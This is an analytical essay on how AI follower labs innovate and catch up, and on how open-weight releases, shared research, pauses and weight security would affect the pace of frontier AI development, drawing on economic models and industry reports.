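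Engram, which DeepSeek published with Peking University in January 2026, gives a language model a large lookup table. A model normally uses several layers of calculation to recognise a fixed phrase such as a person's name and title. With Engram, the last few tokens determine an address in the table, and the model reads the numbers stored there and calculates how much weight to give them. Because the address depends only on the text, the computer can fetch the entry in advance from ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on AI chips. By March 2026, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun had used the idea in Bigram Hash Embedding.

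| Invention | Published | Timing | What it saves | Relation to the usual design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | February 2024 | 11 months before R1 | The critic model during training | Cheaper version |
| MLA | May 2024 | 8 months before R1 | Memory for earlier tokens | Cheaper version |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 3 months after Kimi K2 | Memory and time on long texts | Partly a different branch |
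| Engram | January 2026 | A year after R1 | Chip memory, and calculation on fixed phrases | Partly a different branch |

The order of the inventions gives the exploration argument some support. The two that came before catch-up make a standard method more efficient, while the two that came afterwards replace or add a part of the model. But four well-known cases are too few to establish a trend, and the later two also drew on older ideas. Linear attention came from academic research, and Moonshot's rule modifies one that researchers at MIT and NVIDIA had developed. Tables of short word sequences are older than neural language models.

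Kimi Linear also belonged to a branch that other followers were already exploring. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next had combined linear and ordinary attention in the same three-to-one ratio about seven weeks earlier. MiniMax had used linear attention in a large model in January 2025, but returned to ordinary attention for its M2 model that October. The three followers tried related versions of the same idea in one year and learned something from each other's results, but in the break-even calculation for the exploration argument, their effort would count for less than if they had explored three separate branches.

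All four inventions keep the basic approach of training a large neural network to predict text and then improving it with reinforcement learning. If a neglected branch has to be an alternative to that approach, DeepSeek's and Moonshot's best-known work includes no example of one.

### Scarce compute or spare resources

The two companies may have made these inventions because they were short of compute, not because copying had freed up resources. All four inventions reduce the computation or the memory needed on expensive chips. If spare resources had been the main cause, at least some of the inventions should have aimed at something other than savings. GRPO and MLA also appeared while DeepSeek was still well behind, before it could have saved anything by copying reasoning models.

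Developers with plenty of compute make the same kind of savings, though. Google's Gemma 3 reduces the memory for earlier tokens by letting most attention layers look back only a short distance, a method Microsoft later borrowed. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model whose attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, each 128 numbers long, so a layer stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token. But five of every six attention layers look back only 512 tokens, so on a long text the average is about 2,048 / 6 ≈ 340 numbers per token and layer, less than the 576 that MLA stores. Any company with many users has a reason to look for such savings, so an invention that saves compute doesn't prove that its inventor was short of compute.

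Epoch AI cites MLA and GRPO as evidence of great research taste at labs with little compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. According to Epoch AI, leaders are more cautious about risky ideas because their failed runs cost more.

The size of the run doesn't fully explain this caution. Suppose a leader's training runs take 1,000 units of compute and a follower's take 100, and an untested method will either ruin one run or halve the compute needed for later ones. A failure would waste ten times as much compute for the leader as for the follower, but a success would also save it ten times as much. The leader needs some further reason to be careful, such as the risk of losing its lead after a ruined run. In that case, followers take more risks because they are behind more than because they have less compute, and a follower that catches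 up would become more careful too.

The main evidence against Epoch AI's case is still that OpenAI and Google produced breakthroughs such as scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI considers the objection that thinking of these ideas may not have required much compute, but still finds it telling that rich laboratories developed them. The comparison is less clear for OpenAI than for Google, because OpenAI's early discoveries helped it raise the money for much of its current compute.

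The disagreement partly depends on which inventions count. OpenAI and Google rank higher on a list of the largest breakthroughs, while DeepSeek and Moonshot get more credit on a list of methods that make those breakthroughs cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers may be aiming for a different combination of price and capability, rather than simply racing to build the best model. If so, they would have wanted cheaper versions of the usual design whether or not copying had saved them effort.

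### Microsoft's decision to stay behind

Microsoft is a useful comparison because it was a follower with a great deal of compute and more spare resources than DeepSeek or Moonshot. If spare resources lead to exploration, Microsoft should have explored more than they did. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, publicly described an "off-frontier" strategy of deliberately building models three to six months behind the best ones. According to NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*, he wanted Microsoft to be "a very tight second". He said waiting made models cheaper to build and let the company concentrate on particular uses, while building the best model first would be very expensive and duplicate work.

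How much a follower can save depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls threefold a year, a company that waits three months needs about 24% less compute, and one that waits six months needs about 42% less. At the 16-fold median rate from the forum analysis of 2023–2025 models, the savings would be 50% and 75%. Waiting also lets the follower avoid some failed experiments, a saving these figures don't include.

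Microsoft could wait because it had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI and already used OpenAI's models in its own products. Weeks after OpenAI introduced o1, Microsoft added a similar feature to its assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's own published models at the time included small ones that could run on a personal computer. These served a different use from OpenAI's largest models, but they were still language models.

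Microsoft also stayed behind partly because of its contract with OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that the contract had barred Microsoft from its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. It had also limited the size of the models Microsoft could train. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. His praise in April 2025 for being second is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft would have chosen that position freely.

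Microsoft started to move away from following within months. In August 2025 it announced MAI-1-preview, which systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* describes as its first foundation language model built entirely in-house, trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In November, with the restrictions gone, Suleyman formed a superintelligence team to do frontier research. He expected the full shift to take several years. Microsoft also kept its early access to OpenAI's best models, so it could still benefit from following while it competed.

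By June 2026, Suleyman was telling Semafor (*Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*) that Microsoft's models were as good as the best models of a few months earlier. The off-frontier strategy had aimed for roughly this position, but he now described it as a stage in catching up with the leaders. He also wanted Microsoft to be the cheapest developer at the frontier.

Unusually, Microsoft refused to distil other companies' models. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* says the purpose of training from scratch is long-term self-sufficiency. The technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 argues that distillation is faster but produces models that are harder to steer and less robust, and so less suited to long periods of further training. Microsoft also excluded text written by language models from the 30 trillion tokens it used for pre-training. This approach was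 easier for Microsoft than it would be for a small developer, since Microsoft trained the model on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

Microsoft still relied heavily on published ideas. Besides Gemma 3's attention pattern, it used a design from NVIDIA for the model's experts, which are groups of parameters. The model uses only eight of its 512 experts for each token. Microsoft also followed DeepSeek and Moonshot in leaving experts out of the first layer. The model uses about 35 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and Microsoft says it is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many tests.

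To decide which ideas to adopt, Microsoft trained models of several sizes with and without each change. It then calculated an efficiency gain, which is the compute the existing design would need to match the changed one, divided by the compute the changed one used. A value above 1 means the change is an improvement. In one test, Microsoft put experts in every layer instead of every other layer. The efficiency gain was 0.94, a slight loss, when measured in arithmetic operations, but only 0.73 when measured in running time on Microsoft's machines. Another developer with different chips and software could reasonably reach the opposite decision, which limits how widely one follower's invention will spread.

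Microsoft also found that the apparent benefit of an invention often shrinks as models get larger. A large follower can test for this before committing to an idea, but a small one may have to publish its idea and leave others to test it at scale. Moonshot took the risk that Muon's benefit would shrink this way, since Muon came from the speedrun's much smaller models.

In October 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are used for each token. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), relaying Business Insider, reported that Microsoft's AI head, Suleyman, told staff the model beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter as much compute to train. He based this on private comparisons that used technical information Microsoft had about OpenAI's models.

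Suleyman's public description a month later was more modest. OpenAI had proposed that developers report log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reported that MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819, which Suleyman called "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8, so on this measure Microsoft had come close to the frontier without advancing it.

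If Suleyman's figure for compute is right, Microsoft found large savings, and the frontier would advance faster if OpenAI learned how to make them too. But these savings would again be on the usual design. Once Microsoft stopped coasting, it spent its ample resources on competing directly with the leaders. This counts against the idea that spare resources alone turn followers towards neglected branches, though Microsoft had an extra reason to compete directly, since it wanted to depend less on OpenAI.

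### Improving most where they lagged

Evidence from a larger group of developers suggests the same. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) asked whether developers improve more in areas where they are behind. They used ratings from LM Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, with separate ratings for categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

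For each new release, the researchers measured how much the developer had improved in a category and how far it had previously trailed its best rival in that category. They adjusted for each developer's usual improvement in the category and for changes that affected everyone in the same quarter. A gap 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement (a coefficient of 0.48). The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers that had released enough models to study.

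When a low rating is partly bad luck, the next one tends to be higher even if the developer changes nothing. Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that luck alone did not explain the result. The relationship also held after they adjusted for a model's overall strength, and it was strongest among weaker models. Developers improved mainly in categories where their own models were weak, not simply where a rival was unusually strong.

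The field has become more crowded at the same time, perhaps as a result. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the 10th fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

Some of this narrowing may come from the use of human judges. On LM Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means people prefer the leader's answer about 64% of the time. The 56% preference for GPT-5 over GPT-5-mini would equal a lead of only about 42 points, although the smaller model is considerably worse at some tasks. If most questions are easy enough for both models, a large difference in ability produces a small difference in ratings.

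Developers still have lasting strengths and weaknesses, however. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer did better than its overall strength would predict in every quarter, or worse in every quarter. Cohere, for example, consistently did better than predicted at creative writing. These lasting differences are compatible with the coefficient of 0.48, because the adjustment compares a developer with its own usual record. A developer that is always weak at mathematics could fall further behind than usual and then return to its usual level without ever catching up.

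The differences grew at first and then shrank. Raman and colleagues use a model to explain why some could last. If two developers are equally good at turning investment into each ability, competition on a shared leaderboard can lead them to the same mix of abilities. If one finds coding cheaper to improve and the other finds writing cheaper, each may keep its own strengths even as their overall ratings converge.

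Much of the followers' improvement was in abilities that a rival already had, which is catch-up rather than exploration. But the study measures what models can do, not how developers build them, so a follower could have used a new method to close a gap in mathematics, and two models with the same ratings could have very different designs. The study also does not show that leaderboards caused the convergence.

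### Whether AI research has narrowed

Published papers show more directly which approaches researchers are pursuing. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, sorted about 110,000 AI papers by topic and measured how varied the topics were. Variety grew from the late 2000s, then stalled and began to fall in the mid-2010s. Research became more concentrated on a few topics related to deep learning (neural networks with many layers), even though the number of papers was rising quickly.

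Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than the rest, even after the researchers accounted for the number of papers. A few large technology companies were responsible for most of this difference. OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, which summarises the findings, adds that elite universities such as MIT and Stanford also covered a narrower range than their volume of research would suggest. These universities were also the companies' most frequent partners. Smaller institutions did more to keep the field varied.

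Klinger and colleagues discuss one theory of why extra money might not help. When discoveries build on each other, companies race towards the lines of research that pay off soonest and neglect those with larger benefits later. A general research subsidy intensifies the race because it isn't tied to any line of research. The savings from easier copying resemble such a subsidy, since a follower can spend them on anything. If the theory applies to AI, followers would put most of the savings into the race they are already in.

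Existing tools also favour the dominant approach. Deep learning spread partly because chips designed for video games happened to suit it, and its success then led companies to build more chips and software for it. One reason Microsoft chose standard attention components was that they work with existing fast software. A new approach has to be good enough to compete without that support.

The evidence on papers stops in 2020, before chatbots brought far more money into the field, and leaves out whatever companies kept secret. It also compares companies with universities, so it can't show what individual followers did after catching up. The OECD essay acknowledges that concentration might be efficient if the abandoned topics were dead ends. The model Microsoft described in 2026 is consistent with convergence, since it combines parts from Google, NVIDIA and several Chinese developers. But it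 is less informative about the whole field, because a company trying to catch up will tend to choose parts that others have tested.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a stronger claim in June 2024. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years", because it had led other companies to stop publishing their frontier research and because excitement about its language models had drawn people and money away from everything else. He thought progress had been faster in 2015 and 2016, with about a thousandth as many people, because they were exploring more directions. New Savanna's *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024) quotes the interview.

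The history of published papers supports only part of this. Variety stopped growing in the mid-2010s, when, by Chollet's own account, companies still shared their best results openly. Secrecy therefore can't have started the narrowing, and open publication did not prevent it. This fits the simulations in which groups that can see everyone's results settle too early on one good solution. Secrecy might even have made developers' work more varied, though outsiders could not easily tell.

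Chollet's view that language models were a diversion also looks weaker than it did in 2024. His ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are meant to test whether a system can handle unfamiliar tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored only 5% on them. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model built on a language model, scored 87.5% using a large amount of compute. Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Language models have kept improving quickly since then.

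This doesn't show what other approaches would have achieved with the same money. The success of reasoning models also came partly from variety in research, because they combine language models with reinforcement learning, which had developed largely separately. But a leading developer combined the two in secret, while working within the approach that Chollet thought was crowding out the others.

Rivals reproduced reasoning models within months without seeing OpenAI's method, so secrecy delayed them by far less than five years in that case. Secrecy may harm the field more when research fails. Chollet said that the large laboratories had tried his puzzles, done badly and published nothing. Rivals can see from a successful product that an approach works, but they have no comparable way to learn which approaches a leader tried and gave up.

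## Open release and slower leaders: what happens to the pace of AI

Several of the strongest followers release their models' weights, so customers can avoid paying for a closed model by using a free one that is nearly as good. In 2024, a writer on an online forum argued that such releases probably ease the race between AI developers, contrary to the common claim that they intensify it. In the writer's analysis, a closed model can earn only as much as its advantage over the best open one is worth.

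### What a closed model can still earn

Suppose a model that costs y to train is worth 20√y to its customers. With no open model available, the developer can charge the full value, so its profit is 20√y − y. Profit is highest at a training cost of 100, where the model is worth 200 and the profit is 100.

Now suppose someone releases an open model that cost 16 to train. Customers get a value of 80 from it for free, so they will pay only 120 for the closed model, and the closed developer's profit falls to 20. The developer still does best by spending 100 on training, because the open model reduces its revenue by 80 however much it spends. But an open model that cost 36 to train is worth 120 to customers. The closed model would then bring in only 80, and the developer would lose 20 by training it. A better open model therefore either leaves the developer's spending unchanged or leads it to cancel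 the project.

A developer may also skip an upgrade because it expects a better open model. Suppose the developer already has a model that cost 64 and could spend another 36 to bring it to the level of a model that costs 100. If the best open model remains the one that cost 16, the upgrade raises revenue from 80 to 120, and the gain of 40 exceeds the 36 spent. If an open model worth 180 will appear halfway through the period, the gain falls to 30, and the developer is better off keeping the old model.

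*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) similarly finds that open-weight models change what customers can fall back on, but not how much is invested in safety. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the pressure that makes closed models lose value roughly doubled as the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. The ratio of closed developers' return to society's return fell from 0.74 to 0.51. These estimates suggest that the effect on incentives could be large, but they don't show whether developers cut their research in response.

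The forum model leaves out the reuse effect. Open models can make closed ones cheaper to train, because a developer can study their design or use them to produce training data. In the example with an open model worth 120, a 17% cut in training costs would let the closed project break even. If costs halved, the developer would do best to spend 200, twice as much as it did when there was no open model, on a model worth 400, for a profit of 80. A leader that already knows most of what it could learn from an open model would save much less.

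Commenters also pointed out that governments may race for reasons other than profit. A government that is far behind might decide it can't catch up and look for other ways to protect itself. If an open model then brings its researchers close to the frontier, the government might start spending heavily, and it would care little that the resulting models earn less.

Companies have other motives too. A developer reluctant to push the frontier might aim to stay just ahead of the best open model, so each better open model would lead it to go further. A company that values having the best open model might release its next one sooner when a rival overtakes it. And founders tend to be confident of success, so they could be slow to cut spending when their prospects are poor.

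### Why followers release more than leaders

The forum model assumes that a developer has already released an open model. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models the decision to release, in a race where each developer wants to be as far ahead of its best rival, or as little behind, as possible. A release brings improvements from outside contributors and makes hiring easier, but it also helps rivals. A developer benefits from releasing if its own position improves by more than its best rival's.

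For example, suppose the leader is at 100 points and two followers are at 60 and 55. If the follower at 60 releases its model, it gains 5 points from outside contributions, the leader gains 2 and the other follower gains 15. The releasing follower's gap to the leader shrinks from 40 points to 37, so the release is worthwhile even though the other follower has now passed it in points. If the leader released its model, it might also gain 5 points, but the nearest follower might gain 20. That would cut the lead from 40 points to 25, so the leader keeps its model closed.

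This fits the present pattern, in which DeepSeek and Moonshot release their weights while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed. But Mladenovic and colleagues treat each developer's own research as fixed, so their model can't show whether openness reduces that research.

### If every laboratory shared everything at once

The effect on research could be much larger if leaders also shared what they found. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal laboratories during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

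Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. Because compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, halving the share for capability research from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.1.

Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. A laboratory one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

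The three laboratories also share a danger, because a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three would have earned. Going slower gives safety research more time, which in Gan's main scenario makes a catastrophe less likely. But a laboratory that speeds up considers only the added risk to its own earnings, not the risk to the other two.

Each laboratory therefore accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the accumulated danger by at least

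Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future earnings, κ is how much each month of head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the requirement is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

If a common rule sets the same research share for all three laboratories, none gains a head start, and whoever sets the rule counts the danger to all of them. Another month of delay is then worthwhile even if it reduces the danger by only 0.25%.

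| | Reduction in danger needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for racing are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the value of κ that would make laboratories spend half their compute on research. The model's result is how much slower laboratories would go under a common rule. That result depends on safety research making progress in the extra time. If the research produced nothing useful, laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

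Now suppose that every laboratory publishes each finding about capabilities immediately. All three then work from the same frontier and arrive at the same time, so research no longer improves anyone's odds of winning. A laboratory can also no longer get all the benefit of speed while adding only part of the danger. Its extra research moves the shared arrival date by a third as much as if all three had done it, and adds a third as much danger. The laboratories therefore face the same balance between speed and danger as under the common rule, and choose the same slow pace without anyone imposing it.

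Pooling findings does not speed up research in this model, because the shared frontier advances according to the average of the three laboratories' research shares. Three laboratories that each spend half their compute on research still take 18 months. If they could combine all their research compute without overlap, Gan's formula would give about 12.5 months.

However, adding this reuse effect would not change the pace the laboratories choose. They would still want the pace at which the danger balances the benefit of arriving earlier, but would reach it with less compute. If they thought a catastrophe very unlikely, they would have little reason to hold back, and pooling could speed up the frontier. The model also leaves out the cost of research. In the step-by-step model, that cost is why firms cut their research when copying is instant, even though they face no danger.

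Real releases differ from Gan's ideal case in four ways. First, laboratories publish after a delay, which gives them a head start. At Gan's value of κ, a six-month head start over two otherwise equal rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 33% to 44%. Second, laboratories keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up that research. Third, foreign rivals can read whatever domestic laboratories publish, which the model leaves out. Fourth, most releases today come from followers, while Gan's result requires everyone at the frontier to share.

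Partial sharing might even speed up the race by bringing another developer up to the frontier without removing head starts. In Gan's main calculation, two laboratories take 27.7 months to get through the takeoff period, three take 18 and four take 14.6, because each laboratory has more rivals to beat. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the laboratories share a fixed total of danger. If each additional laboratory adds its own danger instead, each may do less research as more join.

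### Would followers overtake a leader that slowed down?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One company can't achieve much of this slowdown alone. In Gan's model, if one of the three laboratories cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%.

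In the model, an agreement that leaves out speed doesn't help either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed on 29 September, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain just as much from going faster.

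A rule that bound every American company would raise the question of what Chinese companies would do. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Leavy (2026) objected to Amodei's proposal on similar grounds in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. His 2026 proposal tried to prevent this by slowing China too. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres.

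Others think that a slower leader would slow its followers even without new restrictions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *America First* makes the same argument and concludes that the United States might be able to set the pace without a treaty. It adds that American companies could slow their public releases more than their internal research, and so keep their lead. That would hold followers back, but the frontier would slow less than the public releases did.

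### A follower that learns from the leader

Both sides could be partly right. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the follower's gap to the leader each month. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn.

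Suppose the follower is 60 points behind and gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from diffusion. At that speed it would catch a leader that stopped in six months. But once it has closed half the gap, diffusion brings only 4 points a month and its total gain falls to 6. In general, a follower whose own research adds a points a month, and which closes a fraction δ of a gap G through diffusion, needs

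ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months to catch up. Here this is about 12 months, twice as long as its initial speed implied. The follower slows down when the leader stops, but its own research eventually carries it past.

Gan's full model also includes growing compute and AI that speeds up AI research. The follower starts six months behind, and Gan varies how much of its initial progress comes from diffusion. Where diffusion is weaker, the follower's own research is stronger, so that it starts at the same speed. The exception is the last row, where the follower has as much compute as the leader.

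| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Time to catch a leader that stops now | Time to catch up if the follower resumes after both have paused for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months | 3.3 months |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | 2.4 months |

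The times in the last column are shorter because compute keeps growing while development is paused.

A follower that needs little diffusion because its own research is strong catches up sooner, but one that relies on diffusion takes longer if the leader cuts off part of that knowledge. For example, halving the diffusion rate in the first row, without strengthening the follower's own research, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

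A leader can slow down and still stay ahead for good if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research would. In the first row, the follower's own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's at the same capability and date. Because research speed grows with the square root of compute in this model, the leader could cut its research from 50% of its compute to 0.86% and never lose the lead. But the follower would come so close that the leader would have almost no time to react if anything changed. At 0.06%, the share under the common rule without a foreign rival, the follower would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months.

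Who is ahead matters less for aggregate progress. If the leader stops and the follower takes 12 months to catch up, the frontier doesn't move for a year. It then advances as fast as the follower's own research allows, since the follower has no one left to learn from. A pause by the leader can therefore slow the frontier a lot, even if the follower ends up ahead.

The follower might not stay ahead either. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for three years while the follower keeps going and passes it. When the leader resumes, it has 64 times as much compute as when it stopped, and it reaches the end of the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead could still matter if the follower used it before then.

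### How much followers depend on the leader

Nobody has measured the share of followers' progress that comes from diffusion. Gan inferred the 81% from the AI Futures Project's judgement that China is four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped advancing. In a simplified version of the calculation, the share is 94% if China is four months behind and 58% if it is eight. The model can therefore be used to work out what would follow if China depended heavily on American progress, but not to establish that it does.

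In the first row of Gan's table, the follower does its own research as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Planned spending suggests that large Chinese companies could do better. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba, or roughly 11% of the American companies' average of about $160 billion. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a follower with 11% of the leader's compute would do its own research about a third as fast as the leader. This is between the second and third rows of the table, where catching up takes eight or nine months. The comparison is rough, since investment is not the same as compute available for research, and smaller companies such as Moonshot have less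 to spend than Alibaba.

China could also concentrate its compute in a single national project. The AI Futures Project earlier estimated that China had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, while DeepSeek had barely 1% and OpenAI had 5 to 10%. A project that combined most of China's share could match OpenAI's, which would put China closer to the last row of the table.

Chinese developers don't seem to lack skilled researchers. Anthropic describes their talent as world-class and says that a shortage of compute holds them back. It says they stay close to the frontier through distillation and loopholes in export controls. CEPA, a think tank, objects to treating Chinese achievements as theft and points to Moonshot's founder, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and interned at Google Brain and Meta before returning to China. Talent and distillation can both contribute to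 a developer's progress. A skilled team can make better use of another model's outputs, and can also do more without them.

Training two versions of a model, one with outputs from American models in its data and one without, would measure only part of this dependence. It would miss what the developer had learned from American models' designs or from knowing that something was possible. A real slowdown by the leaders would be a better test, as long as their followers' compute didn't change at the same time.

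### Research transparency between rivals

Some proposals would use openness to slow the race. One of the AI Futures Project's options for domestic regulation would require companies to spend, for example, 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but publication makes the distinction less important, because a company that used this compute to improve its models' capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor. The proposal deliberately weakens the incentive to improve capabilities, which is the effect that worries people who want faster progress.

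Publication could also make the safety research less useful. A company that had to publish everything might not use its best code and methods in safety experiments, because rivals could copy them. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a requirement of only about 5% and allowing exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's architecture.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, described a more ambitious proposal, called Plan A, in a 2026 interview with Lawfare. The United States and China would agree to do all new AI research and training in data centres that inspectors from several countries could monitor. The inspectors would make sure everything done there was logged and published, while customers' use of finished models would stay private. In the scenario that illustrates the plan, developers build superintelligence (AI better than the best humans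 at everything) in 2040 instead of 2030.

Openness in Plan A lets each country check that the other isn't cheating, and lets outside scientists examine how developers train their models. Publishing the main methods also helps companies in other countries catch up, which Kokotajlo wants because he fears that a few companies or one government could otherwise control the most powerful AI. Amodei's proposal would instead slow followers down by restricting their access to chips.

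Complete and immediate publication would also come close to Gan's ideal case and remove much of the reward for being first. But Plan A relies mainly on agreed limits to slow development, and these could fail. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times as fast, so 100 times as much would make it about ten times as fast. If the agreement collapsed after years of building data centres, the race would resume at a much higher speed. Plan A therefore includes a way to destroy the new data centres if that happens.

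Gan's companion paper examines how long a mutual pause could last. Each country can cheat by secretly continuing its research, and the less time the other would have to respond, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating. As compute grows, the necessary monitoring eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. This happens after 18.9 months in Gan's main example, but after 2.5 months if the follower gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion instead of 81%, because the follower can then catch up sooner on its own. The exact durations depend on values that Gan chose for illustration.

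### Whether better security would intensify the race

Many people who want to slow AI development also want companies to protect their models' weights from theft. One forum post raises the possibility that better security could make countries race harder. If a rival can easily steal the winner's weights, the winner's lead won't last long. Better security would make the lead last longer, so winning would be more valuable and losing would be worse. The author doesn't claim that this is likely or that better security would do more harm than good.

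Gan's model of competing laboratories gives an idea of how large such an effect could be. If a head start affects the odds of winning half as much as in the main calculation, laboratories devote 8% of their compute to research instead of 50% and take 29.4 months to get through takeoff. If it affects the odds twice as much, they devote 95% and take 14.6 months. Better security might make a head start more decisive, although Gan varied only how decisive it was, not security itself.

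Better security would also let a leader pause safely for longer. In Gan's companion model, halving the rate of diffusion adds nearly three months to the follower's catch-up time. But without a rule that limits their speed, leaders might use the longer lead to go faster, because winning would be worth more. Better security could therefore slow progress at the frontier if leaders had already agreed to limit their research, but speed it up if they were still racing.
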